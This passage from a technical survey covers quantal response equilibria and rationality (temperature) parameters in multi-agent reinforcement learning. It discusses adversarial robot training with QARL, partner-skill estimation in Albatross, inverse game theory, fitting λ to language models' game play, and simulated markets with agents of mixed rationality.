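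*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) proves that temporary exploration of this kind can improve or reduce the players' final payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor, depending on the game. A schedule that slowly lowers the temperature can therefore determine which equilibrium the players reach, as well as how quickly.

### Why zero-sum games behave better

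Now suppose that player 2 earns 1 for choosing differently from player 1. If player 2 picks A more often, player 1 does too, but player 2 then picks A less often. This counteracts the original deviation, so the even split is the only equilibrium at every positive temperature.

The same is true of zero-sum Markov games, where the players act over many steps and their joint actions determine the next state. Consider a single objective that player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises:

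expected reward of player 1 + τ₁ × entropy of player 1 − τ₂ × entropy of player 2.

*Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proves that, under a standard assumption, this game has exactly one equilibrium whenever the two temperatures are equal and positive. The earlier concern about conventions therefore doesn't apply here, although each policy still depends on both temperatures.

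*Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proves that, with suitable updates, the players' current policies converge to this equilibrium at an exponential rate. However, the guarantee is impractical for training robots. With ten states and γ = 0.99, it covers learning rates only up to about 3 × 10⁻¹². Using it to get within 0.1 of a Nash equilibrium with ten actions per player requires a temperature of about 0.0001. The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions, whereas the robots choose continuous forces.

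### What Proposition 4.3 establishes

The game studied by Reddi and colleagues has two players. The protagonist, with policy μ and temperature β, tries to complete a task. The adversary, with policy ν and temperature α, tries to reduce the protagonist's reward. In Proposition 4.3 they write the policies as

μ(a | s, β) ∝ exp(Q_ν(s, a, β)/β)

ν(a | s, α) ∝ exp(−Q_μ(s, a, α)/α)

and state that the pair forms a QRE. Q_ν is the protagonist's action-value against the adversary's policy, and Q_μ is the protagonist's performance when the adversary takes a given action. They give no separate proof, relying on the resemblance between these formulas and the definition of a QRE.

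The proposition is correct if each value function uses the other player's equilibrium policy. The subscript ν then depends on α, so Q_ν depends on both temperatures, although the notation shows only β. Read this way, the proposition nearly restates the definition of the equilibrium, in which each policy is the softmax response to the other. It doesn't prove that the equilibrium is unique or that training will find it.

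*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which computes one player's softmax response to fixed opponents, from a QRE, which requires every player's response to be consistent with the others' at once. Training a conditioned adversary against a frozen protagonist therefore gives the adversary's best responses at many temperatures, but not a family of equilibria, because the protagonist does not adapt to the adversary at each temperature.

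The single objective above subtracts the adversary's entropy bonus from the protagonist's score, but soft actor-critic gives each player a bonus only for its own entropy. Both versions have the same equilibria in a one-step game, because the protagonist's choice can't affect how random the adversary is. In a longer game it can, so the equilibria may differ.

Suppose the protagonist can go left, to a state where the adversary has one action, or right, to a state where it has two, and no action affects the reward. Under the single objective, going right lowers the protagonist's value by α log 2, so the odds of going left are 2^(α/β) to 1. These are 2 to 1 when the temperatures are equal and 1,024 to 1 when the adversary's temperature α is ten times the protagonist's β. With separate soft actor-critic learners, the protagonist is indifferent between left and right. The uniqueness theorem applies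 to the single objective, so it doesn't directly cover separate learners.

The definition of a QRE in a Markov game also varies. Pham and colleagues put only ordinary future rewards in the softmax, while Proposition 4.3 uses soft action-values, which also include later entropy bonuses. As the fork examples showed, these choices can lead to quite different behaviour at the same temperature.

### How Quantal Adversarial RL works

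Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. It alternates between training a protagonist to perform a task and training an adversary to disrupt it, for example by pushing a walking robot's feet. They hoped that a robot that withstands these pushes would also cope with unfamiliar conditions. But an adversary that becomes effective too early can prevent the protagonist from learning the task.

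Quantal Adversarial RL (QARL), the method of Reddi and colleagues, begins with a more random adversary and cools it. Garrido-Merchán's game shows why this could help. Let player 1 be a fully rational protagonist and player 2 an adversary whose temperature falls:

| Adversary's temperature α | Protagonist picks A | Reward against this adversary | Reward against the worst adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
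| Very large | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.28 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.20 | −0.61 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Near zero | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Against a random adversary, the protagonist faces an ordinary optimisation problem, and its best policy is to always pick A. That policy is fragile, because it loses 1 every time against an adversary that always picks B. As the adversary's temperature falls, the protagonist moves towards a policy that earns 0.2 against any opponent.

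Each iteration of QARL has these steps:

1. Draw several adversary temperatures from a gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers.
2. For each temperature, let the two players act together and update the adversary after each step.
3. Repeat with the same temperatures, now updating the protagonist.
4. Measure the protagonist's performance and adjust the temperature distribution.

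The last step moves the distribution as close as possible, in KL divergence, to a target distribution concentrated near zero. The protagonist's expected performance under the new distribution must be at least a threshold ξ, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one must be at most 0.5. If performance falls below the threshold, the temperature stays the same or rises again.

The initial distribution has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.007, and the target has a mean of 0.001. The second constraint lets a single update lower the mean from 0.05 to about 0.043. If the protagonist always performed well enough, the distribution could reach its target in about 13 updates.

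In most tasks, a very low score counts as coping with the adversary. The threshold for the hopping robot is 5 out of a possible 500 in a 500-step episode. Reddi and colleagues chose this threshold to detect a catastrophically poor policy, so the adversary can become more rational long before the robot hops well. The threshold for a quadruped in a maze is much stricter, at 2,000 out of a possible 2,500.

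The adversary and protagonist networks take different inputs from those in Proposition 4.3. Both receive the adversary's temperature α, but neither receives the protagonist's temperature β, because the automatic tuner from soft actor-critic adjusts it during training. The networks therefore learn policies for different values of α while β changes, so a user can't request the equilibrium for a chosen pair of temperatures.

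Giving α to the protagonist lets it respond differently to careless and careful adversaries. Reddi and colleagues call this input useful for adaptation but not strictly necessary. A deployed robot faces wind or a slippery floor, which have no known temperature, so someone has to choose α. Setting it near zero selects the behaviour learned against the most rational adversary.

The second player also limits the reuse of experience at other temperatures, because the next state depends on both players' actions. If we relabel one of the adversary's transitions with a new α, the protagonist's action in it was still a response to the old α. QARL avoids this error by storing the original temperature with each transition. Old transitions can still reflect an earlier, less trained opponent, and the memory is large enough to keep every transition from the 200 iterations.

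### Results on simulated robots

Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including balancing poles, running and hopping, with ten training runs per task. They measured performance by freezing each finished protagonist and training a new adversary against it. They measured robustness by removing the adversary and varying physical properties such as mass and friction.

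They compared QARL with ordinary RARL and with a version that adds noise to the updates so that training can escape poor solutions. Two other methods gradually raised the adversary's maximum force, one on a fixed schedule and the other with QARL's automatic rule. The average changes relative to soft actor-critic trained without an adversary were:

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
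| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with noisy updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force raised on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force raised automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |

Every method that trained with an adversary, except QARL, did worse against a new adversary than plain soft actor-critic, which had trained without one. This suggests that the strong forces disrupted their training. QARL avoided this drop in performance, but its gain was small. Its main advantage was in coping with changed physical conditions.

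In a separate test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind across part of its path. RARL learned a policy that didn't solve the maze. The QARL robot learned to anchor itself with one leg and move forward with the others, and it still reached the goal in wind four times as strong as in training. Of the other methods, only the automatic force curriculum succeeded at that strength, and not every time.

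### What the experiments isolate

In the theory behind QARL, training begins against a completely irrational adversary with an infinite temperature, but the experiments begin at a temperature of about 0.05. That is ten times the initial temperature of the ordinary soft actor-critic agents, but it may not produce random behaviour. If one push reduces the protagonist's reward by 0.5 more than another, an adversary at τ = 0.05 is about 22,000 times as likely to choose it. A push that knocks the robot over can reduce the reward by far more than 0.5.

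Some of the adversaries, however, are very weak. The one in the two-link pendulum task can apply a force of at most 0.0005, so single pushes may differ by much less than 0.05 in value, in which case the adversary would act almost at random. The adversary's initial rationality therefore depends on the task. The results support starting the adversary at a higher temperature and lowering it, but they don't cover the full range from random to rational play.

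The comparison with RARL also doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, because the RARL adversary is a soft actor-critic agent with an automatically tuned temperature. The two methods differ in how the temperature changes and in whether the networks receive it as an input.

Three further experiments varied QARL's curriculum on two locomotion tasks. One lowered the temperature linearly, one replaced the distribution with a single temperature, and one drew only one temperature per iteration. Another experiment varied the KL limit on three tasks and found that an intermediate limit gave the best robustness. With a low limit, the temperature fell too slowly for the adversary to become rational by the end of training, and with a high limit, the adversary changed too abruptly for the protagonist to adapt.

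None of these experiments isolates the effect of conditioning on temperature. Doing so would require keeping the same temperature schedule but removing the temperature from the networks' inputs. The linear and single-temperature versions come closest, since they use only one temperature at a time, but they also change the schedule. Removing the input from the adversary and the protagonist separately would help, because it serves a different purpose in each.

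Reddi and colleagues don't use the conditioned adversary in their final tests either, but train a new adversary against each frozen protagonist. A conditioned adversary could in principle test a trained robot against opponents of different skill levels. Their evidence supports a temperature curriculum, but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from temperature-conditioned functions.

### Later work on adversarial training

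Two of QARL's developers co-wrote *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo, 2025), which applies the curriculum to a simulated four-legged robot that avoids moving obstacles. One policy chooses the robot's direction and speed, and another moves its legs. The adversary is a box that slides sideways to block the robot's path.

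They tested the robot in rooms with a well-trained moving obstacle and two fixed obstacles in random positions. Over ten seeds, the average robustness score was 0.39 with the temperature curriculum and 0.13 with RARL. Training with a fixed or randomly moving obstacle gave a score of zero. The scores have a percentage sign in the published table, but they make more sense as fractions, which would mean success rates of 39 and 13 per cent.

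Holgado-Alvarez and colleagues also plotted the adversary's entropy, which fell gradually during training. This is direct evidence that the curriculum made the adversary less random. They don't list the adversary's temperature among the navigation policy's inputs, so the protagonist may not need it. Again, there is no comparison with and without conditioning.

More recent methods control the adversary's strength instead of its rationality. A high-temperature adversary can still push with full force, but often in an ineffective direction, whereas one with a force limit pushes weakly in the most damaging direction. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026) trains a drone to land on a ship and adjusts the air turbulence according to how often the adversary wins. The turbulence rises by 5 per cent if the adversary wins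 less than 20 per cent of the time and falls by 5 per cent if it wins more than 40 per cent of the time.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the limit separately for each state and action, so that the protagonist can always recover a chosen fraction of the reward at stake. For example, if the protagonist could earn 100 undisturbed and 20 under the worst attack, a fraction of 0.5 restricts the adversary to attacks that leave at least 60 achievable. The fraction directly specifies how much of the reward at stake remains achievable, whereas the effect of a given temperature depends on the gaps between action-values.

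### QRE beyond zero-sum games

In 2026, Pham and colleagues extended these equilibria to games where the players' interests partly agree. They model traffic as such a game, with road users who make softmax errors. On two large collections of recorded driving, their model predicted drivers' actions 18 per cent better than a method that assumes fully rational drivers, and had a collision rate of 1.2 per cent. They prove that their learning rule converges to a QRE if the game satisfies a monotonicity condition, which limits how strongly the players' changes reinforce each other.

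A temperature above 2R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward, is sufficient for this. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 200, and play above it would be almost random in most games. At more realistic temperatures, whether the guarantee holds depends on the structure of the game.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, combine softmax errors with risk aversion, so each player also guards against unfavourable behaviour by the others. They describe the resulting equilibrium as unique and prove that its policies change smoothly with the estimated payoffs. A Nash equilibrium can instead jump when an estimate changes slightly, which is a serious problem for agents that must learn the payoffs. In coordination tasks, their agents did about as well as Nash-based agents with the partners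 they had trained with and were considerably more robust with unfamiliar ones.

However, the equilibrium can't be unique at every temperature. In the coordination game at τ = 0.25, with one of their standard risk measures and a risk-aversion parameter of 1, there is still an equilibrium in which both players pick A about 97 per cent of the time and, by symmetry, another in which both pick B that often. Risk aversion has little effect here because each player is already nearly certain of the other's choice. The players still need a common convention, or a temperature high enough that only one equilibrium remains.

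## Estimating another player's rationality and responding to it

In a game, a player's best policy depends on everyone's temperature. A player who meets a stranger has to estimate the stranger's temperature from the stranger's moves and then choose a policy that suits the estimate.

A network that takes its own temperature as an input can imitate players of different skill. If it also takes another player's temperature, it can adapt to that player's skill, whether as a partner or an opponent, while staying close to optimal itself. Quantal Adversarial RL uses both inputs, but it doesn't need to estimate the temperature because its training algorithm sets it.

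Mahlau and colleagues combined both kinds of conditioning with estimation in a program called Albatross. Their "temperature" is the inverse temperature 1/τ, written λ from here on. It ranges from λ = 0, which is random play, to λ = 10, which still allows some errors. For example, if winning is worth 1 and losing −1, a move that raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points is worth 0.1 more than the alternative. At λ = 10, the odds that a player chooses the better move are only 2.7 to 1.

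### Training a weak player, then a strong one

Albatross extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and using tree search to improve its moves. AlphaZero's search can examine the opponent's reply to each move, but there is no reply when both players move at once, so Albatross solves a small game at each point in the search.

The first stage trains a "proxy" network to play like people of any skill:

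1. Draw λ between 0 and 10 and keep it for the whole episode.
2. From the current position, list every combination of the players' moves to a fixed depth.
3. Score the final positions with the proxy's value network, which takes λ as an input.
4. Treat the scores that follow from one position as a payoff table. Find its quantal response equilibrium with every player at λ, and pass the expected payoffs back up the tree.
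5. At the root, train the policy network on the equilibrium probabilities and the value network on the expected payoffs.

The second stage trains a response network, which takes the λ of every other player as an input. The search works the same way, but the proxy now supplies the other players' move probabilities. The response network learns the softmax of its own payoffs at a fixed λ of 10. The proxy also makes the other players' actual moves in these episodes, so the response network trains on positions that weak players tend to reach.

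The search passes expected payoffs up the tree without entropy bonuses, so the proxy learns the average reward the player will collect from each state rather than a soft value function in the strict sense. This average reward is the last of the four options in the earlier two-step problem.

Mahlau and colleagues also changed how they sampled λ during training by passing a uniform draw through a cosine. This gives more samples near both ends of the range, where networks tend to be least accurate. On a Battlesnake board small enough to solve exactly, the change reduced the proxy's error over most of the range, especially near λ = 0.

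### What the weak player expects

Mahlau and colleagues call the result a smooth best response logit equilibrium. Each weak player behaves as if everyone in the game had the same λ, and the strong player responds to that behaviour. An older concept, the quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, instead assumes that the weak player makes softmax errors but knows the strong player's actual policy. Such knowledge is plausible after many games together, but not in a first encounter.

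Garrido-Merchán's game from the previous section shows the difference. Let player 2 be weak, with λ = 1. If it expects an equally weak opponent, it picks A with probability 0.39. The strong player could then use any of these policies:

| Strong player's policy | Probability of A | Payoff if the weak player expects an equal | Payoff if the weak player knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | 0.00 | 0.22 | −0.76 |
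| Softmax response at λ = 10 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Quantal Stackelberg | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The exact response earns slightly more against a naive opponent but loses heavily against one who anticipates it. The softened response that Albatross learns gives up little against either. Mahlau and colleagues chose it for a different reason: an exact best response can jump between actions whose values are nearly equal, which makes it an unstable training target. In one Overcooked kitchen, response networks trained on the softened target did slightly better and varied less between runs.

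Assuming that weak players expect the others to be as weak as they are also simplifies the networks. Each weak player's policy then depends only on its own temperature, so the proxy needs only one temperature input, regardless of the number of players.

### Estimating λ from observed moves

To use the response network with a stranger, Albatross needs the stranger's λ. Suppose we watch a player make K choices. In choice k, action a is worth u_k(a), and the player takes action a_k. If the player follows a softmax at λ, the log-probability of the whole record is

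l(λ) = Σ [λ · u_k(a_k) − log Σ exp(λ · u_k(a))],

where the outer sum runs over the choices and the inner one over the available actions. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the λ that makes l largest. Differentiating gives

l′(λ) = Σ [u_k(a_k) − average of u_k under the softmax at λ].

At the best estimate of λ, the slope is zero, so the total value of the player's actions equals the expected total for a softmax player with that λ. If the player did better than a softmax player with some λ would on average, the estimate should be higher than that λ.

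The second derivative is minus the sum of the variances of u_k under the softmax. Variances are never negative, so l is concave in λ and any local maximum is also a global maximum. This lets Albatross find the maximum by bisection. It computes the slope at the middle of the range, keeps the upper half if the slope is positive and the lower half otherwise, and repeats.

Take ten choices between actions worth 1 and 0. A softmax player picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λ)), and setting this equal to the observed share gives the estimate:

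| Better action chosen | Estimated λ | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | −0.85, raised to 0 | Infinite |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | Infinite |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| 10 of 10 | Infinite, lowered to 10 | 0.1 |

For the player with eight correct choices, bisection starts at λ = 5, where the softmax would be right 99 per cent of the time. That is too often, so the search moves down to 2.5 and then to 1.25. At 1.25 the softmax would be right only 78 per cent of the time, which is too low, so the search moves back up towards 1.39.

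After ten choices, the 95 per cent likelihood interval around 1.39 still runs from almost 0 to about 3.3, so the player could be choosing nearly at random. A choice between two equally good actions carries no information about λ, and a choice in which one action is far better carries little, because almost everyone takes it. A choice between two actions is most informative when the gap between their values is about 2.4 times the temperature. The player then picks the better one 92 per cent of the time.

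The proof of concavity assumes that the values u_k do not change with λ. In a game, these values depend on what the other players do, so Albatross computes them as if the others followed the proxy's policy at λ = 10. This keeps the calculation simple, but it doesn't quite match the proxy's training, in which a weak player's opponents were equally weak. If the values changed with temperature, as in a temperature-conditioned Q(s, a, τ), the likelihood could have several peaks.

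### Cooking with an unfamiliar partner

Mahlau and colleagues tested cooperation in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, and an episode lasts 400 steps. The partner was a network trained to imitate recorded human play.

Averaged over five kitchen layouts, Albatross scored 37.6 per cent more than PECAN, the previous best method, which sorts partners into low, medium and high skill. Albatross led in every layout except Forced Coordination, where one cook can reach only the ingredients and dishes and the other only the pots and the serving counter. At low λ, a nearly random partner there produces hardly any soup, so the response network gets little reward to learn from.

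In another layout, the partner stands closer to the serving counter. When a soup is ready and the partner's λ is 10, Albatross leaves the partner to serve it and fetches an onion for the next soup. When the partner's λ is 0, Albatross picks up a dish and serves the soup itself.

The estimate settled within 10 to 30 steps, depending on the layout. Mahlau and colleagues call this convergence to the true value, but convergence alone doesn't show that the estimate is right, because a network that imitates people has no built-in λ. They got more convincing evidence by switching off the estimator and giving the response network a fixed λ. In every layout but Forced Coordination, the reward was highest when this λ was close to the estimate. Small errors had little effect on the reward, but greatly overestimating the partner's rationality reduced it considerably, as one would expect if Albatross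 leaves essential jobs to a partner who does not do them.

The imitated partner also differed considerably from a human player. People did nothing in 58 per cent of the recorded human moves, perhaps because the game ran too fast for them to react. Mahlau and colleagues therefore followed PECAN's set-up, which removes the "stay" action from the partner's choices and forces a random move after more than three steps in one place. Both changes alter the behaviour that Albatross uses to estimate the partner's rationality.

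### Partners whose errors do not fit the model

Mahlau and colleagues also tried scripted partners. A softmax player's mistakes are mostly cheap, but these partners repeat a fixed habit whatever it costs, such as leaving dishes all over the kitchen. They compared Albatross with methods that train against varied groups of partners. One of these, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), trains with partners who pursue goals of their own, so its training should suit this test better:

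| Layout | Partner's habit | HSP | Albatross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantage | Puts onions in the pot | 376.8 ± 9.9 | 342.5 ± 11.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantage | Puts onions in the pot and delivers soup | 300.1 ± 4.1 | 309.2 ± 11.1 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions everywhere | 121.2 ± 12.6 | 143.9 ± 2.4 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves dishes everywhere | 115.4 ± 7.4 | 117.4 ± 0.7 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves onions everywhere | 107.5 ± 3.5 | 119.6 ± 1.2 |
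| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes everywhere | 78.5 ± 4.1 | 78.9 ± 4.3 |

Albatross was clearly better in two cases, clearly worse in one, and close in the other three. It may do well because a partner with a useless habit gets a low λ, which leads Albatross to play without relying on that partner, and this is a sensible response to many kinds of unhelpful partner. The one clear loss was with a partner who reliably did something useful. A single number for overall skill cannot represent a partner who is dependable at one job and very bad at the others.

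### Exploiting weak opponents in Battlesnake

In Battlesnake, players steer snakes around a grid, and a snake dies if it hits a wall or another snake's body. Mahlau and colleagues varied the opponents' skill by changing the number of steps in their tree search. They compared Albatross with an AlphaZero adapted to simultaneous moves, which used the same kind of search and always assumed λ = 10. Both had the same total training time, so each of Albatross's two networks trained for half as long as AlphaZero.

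Albatross did better than AlphaZero in all three versions of the game, though the two performed about equally against strong opponents. Its lead was usually largest against the weakest opponents. In the two-player version with randomly appearing food, however, the lead was largest against opponents of medium strength, who sometimes made moves that AlphaZero had not predicted because it assumes perfect play.

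In a four-player tournament, Albatross finished with a higher rating than AlphaZero, even though AlphaZero's estimated rationality λ was 9.99, almost the maximum. This happened because AlphaZero played nearly optimally for a game against perfect opponents, while most of its opponents made mistakes.

Some of these games barely provide enough moves for the method to estimate λ. The simplest version lasts at most 24 turns. Mahlau and colleagues suggest starting from a prior estimate, for instance from an online leaderboard, which would also prevent a few lucky moves from pushing the estimate to the top of the range. The search restricts the method more, because it needs a simulator of the game and the number of joint moves grows exponentially with the number of players. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint moves per step, and four would have 1,296.

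### Consistent players who look random

Mahlau and colleagues give an example in which the estimate misreads a sensible partner. Two players each choose action 1 or 2 and always receive the same payoff:

| | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observer picks 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Observer picks 2 | 1 | 2 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both players pick action 1 and one where both pick action 2. An observer who has learned the first convention expects action 1, so a partner who always picks action 2 seems to choose the worst action every time, and the observer estimates their λ as the lowest value allowed. If that minimum is 0, the observer expects random play, against which action 1 earns 2 on average and action 2 earns 1.5. The observer therefore keeps picking action 1 and earns nothing. Mahlau and colleagues describe both players settling on action 2, but this requires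 the allowed range of λ to extend far enough below zero for the observer to expect action 2 more than 60 per cent of the time.

Something similar happens when a partner cannot do what the observer expects. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the partner cannot take the first. It always takes the second, its best available option. The average value of its choices is 1, the same as for uniformly random choices among all three actions, so the observer estimates λ = 0. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) addresses this case with robots by inferring which actions a partner can take. Its model still allows for imperfect choices, but only among those actions.

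Other recent work on Overcooked replaces the temperature with a description of the partner's style. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) groups partners' behaviour into clusters, infers which cluster a new partner belongs to, and switches to a policy trained for that cluster. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) conditions one policy on a learned representation of the partner's strategy and reports leading results with both human and simulated partners. These methods can represent conventions and habits that λ cannot, but they depend on having trained with similar partners, and a style is harder than a single number to estimate from a few moves.

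### Payoff scale and unknown goals

Albatross can estimate λ because it is given the rewards. An observer who doesn't know them can infer only the ratio of values to temperature from behaviour. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this problem for zero-sum games in which both players have the same unknown temperature and the payoffs are a weighted sum of known features. They fix the overall size of the weights by assumption and prove that the weights and temperature can then be recovered together, provided the observed play isn't uniformly random and contains enough information to determine every weight. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it.

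The temperature estimate is accurate only if the assumed size is accurate. In one of their tests, the true size was 5 and the true temperature was 2. An observer that assumed a size of 1 would estimate a temperature of 0.4, however much data it had. It would still estimate the relative importance of the features correctly, which is enough for many purposes.

Estimates from different experiments therefore need converting to a common payoff scale before they can be compared. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) quotes human values of λ between 4 and 16 for payoffs from 0 to 1. Its own payoffs are around half a cent, so the same range becomes 800 to 3,200 per dollar.

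Fixing the scale does not settle what a player wants. Since Q − V equals τ log π at the soft optimum, the reward must satisfy

R(s, a) = V(s) + τ log π(a | s) − γ · E[V(s′)].

Belomestny and colleagues show that any function of the state can replace V here, and the resulting reward still explains the behaviour perfectly. The simplest choice is V = 0, which gives R = τ log π. So at any temperature, a policy that gives every action nonzero probability is exactly the softmax policy for some reward, and a statement about a player's rationality always depends on an assumption about their goals.

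*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result that an observer can identify an agent's rewards up to a constant by watching it in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics. If the rewards are already known, for instance when a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, the observer can instead try to infer what the player believes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that without such information, a fitted reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

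In a driving setting, *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) estimates two players' inverse temperatures and the weights in their payoffs together, by maximum likelihood on their recorded joint actions. When each player has two actions, there are four joint outcomes, and because their frequencies sum to one, only three are independent. Data from one such game therefore cannot determine all four parameters (an inverse temperature and a payoff weight for each player) unless the model adds restrictions.

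### Separating bias from noise

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses systematic errors in the human preferences used to train language models. Developers usually fix one rationality parameter for all judgements. If people's judgements are biased, more data only makes the model more confident in the bias. The paper proposes varying the parameter so that judgements likely to be biased count for less.

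Another option is to model the bias directly. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people and ChatGPT judge which of two cages a sample came from. Its choice model has separate terms for an outright preference for one cage, giving too little weight to the prior odds, and noise. It can therefore describe a subject who always ignores the prior odds as biased but with little noise, whereas a model with only a single λ would attribute the subject's errors to noise. Estimating the extra parameters takes more data, and the modeller has to guess the form of the bias beforehand.

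### Rationality parameters fitted to language models

Language models are useful for testing these estimates because researchers can ask them the same question thousands of times. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, fitted λ to seven models and then published a correction of their first results. In a bluffing game, the five models with usable data had λ values from 0.53 to 1.11. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, λ was about 0 for every model with usable data, with upper limits of 0.002 or less.

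A λ of 0 would mean random play, but these models cooperated in at least 85 per cent of rounds. The assumed payoffs probably explain the mismatch. The fitted formula gives most weight to the immediate reward, so it generally favours defection against a partner who cooperates. A model that steadily cooperates therefore appears to prefer the worse action, and the estimate of λ stops at its lower limit of 0, as it would for the partner who always picks action 2.

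The bluffing game also gave misleading values of λ. GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ and also bluffed least. For all five models, a single fitted bluffing rate predicted new choices at least as well as the softmax. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed more often when it held a better hidden number, the opposite of the equilibrium strategy. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested their estimator on simulated players, it accurately recovered moderate values of λ from 18 or more games. The error therefore came from the assumed values of the actions, and more data would not have helped.

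The correction also revealed a more basic problem, which was that some recorded moves were not the model's own. Kimi K2 often used up its output limit on hidden reasoning and returned no answer, so the software recorded a default move. This happened in 99.5 per cent of its turns in the bluffing game and 78 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, where the default was to defect. The first version of the study had estimated Kimi K2's λ at 1.10 in the prisoner's dilemma and described its defections as strategic.

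An estimate of a player's rationality also depends on what the observer assumes the player expects of others. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) compared four open-weight models with people in 144 small games. It estimated a slope for how strongly each player's choices followed payoffs, assuming the player expected a random opponent. Three models had slopes about twice as steep as the human one. The fourth, the reasoning model GPT-OSS, had a slope in the human range, even though its choices were the least random and it took the action that game theory prescribes more often than the others. Its choices fitted a player who thinks about the opponent's reasoning better than one who expects random moves. Its slope was modest because the assumed belief was wrong for this model.

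Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models in matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice. In the symmetric version, each model chose each action about half the time overall. Foster varied the order in which the prompt listed the actions, and Gemma 4, when allowed to reason, picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. An observer who looked only at overall frequencies could easily read any of the six models as having λ = 0, even though these Gemma 4 choices were completely predictable from the order.

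Foster also raised all the prizes tenfold. With a fixed temperature and unchanged beliefs, a softmax would turn odds of 2 to 1 into about 1,000 to 1, but no model's average choice frequency moved by more than 4.4 percentage points. Some choices had little room to change because they were already nearly certain, and no money was at stake. Still, a softmax could match such stable behaviour only if its temperature rose roughly in proportion to the prizes, so a λ estimated at one prize level would not apply at another.

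## Simulating populations with mixed rationality levels

A market can have hundreds of participants, some careful and some careless. Estimating a temperature for each one from their moves, as Albatross does for a single partner in a cooking game, quickly becomes impractical. A modeller can instead estimate how temperatures are distributed across the population.

Researchers usually simulate such populations with agent-based models, in which many agents follow rules and the modeller observes the resulting prices or shortages. Critics object that the modeller writes these rules by hand, so the results depend on the modeller's judgement. Reinforcement learning can find the rules automatically, but the goal is normally agents that make no mistakes. Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train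 one policy that can act as agents of many skill levels.

### One policy for the whole market

Each agent optimizes the reference-policy objective. Its reference is a prior belief, the distribution over actions it would follow without thinking. Evans and Ganesh call λ, the weight on the KL penalty, a processing cost. Here λ acts as a temperature, whereas in Albatross it was an inverse temperature.

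The shared network takes the agent's observation, identity number, λ and prior as inputs. Each agent's λ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and negative draws are set to zero. A simulation with 100 agents therefore requires fitting only μ and σ instead of 100 separate values of λ.

Agents do not see each other's costs, but they train against the whole population, so they learn to respond to its actual mix. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer had earlier studied two equilibria for such populations in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, one in which players know the true distribution of responsiveness to payoffs and another in which they underestimate how responsive the others are. Training by simulation should lead towards the first, although Evans and Ganesh relate their method to a looser version in which beliefs may be wrong.

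The λ in the published formula is unsafe to read directly as a temperature. When an agent takes action a, the formula subtracts λ · π(a | s) log(π(a | s)/q(a | s)) from its reward, where q is the prior. Averaging over the agent's actions multiplies by π(a | s) a second time, so the expected penalty is not λ times the KL divergence. Removing the π(a | s) before the logarithm would correct this. For an agent that chooses almost evenly among 25 actions, the extra factor is about 0.04, so λ = 1 would produce much less randomness than a temperature of 1.

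### The case against two simpler methods

Evans and Ganesh object to training fully rational agents and adding random errors to their actions afterwards, because the other agents would not have learned to respond to those errors. In their example, rock-paper-scissors, both players choose the three moves equally often in equilibrium. If one player always picks scissors, an opponent who met this habit in training would play rock and win every round. An opponent who trained only against equilibrium play would keep choosing at random and win a third of the rounds.

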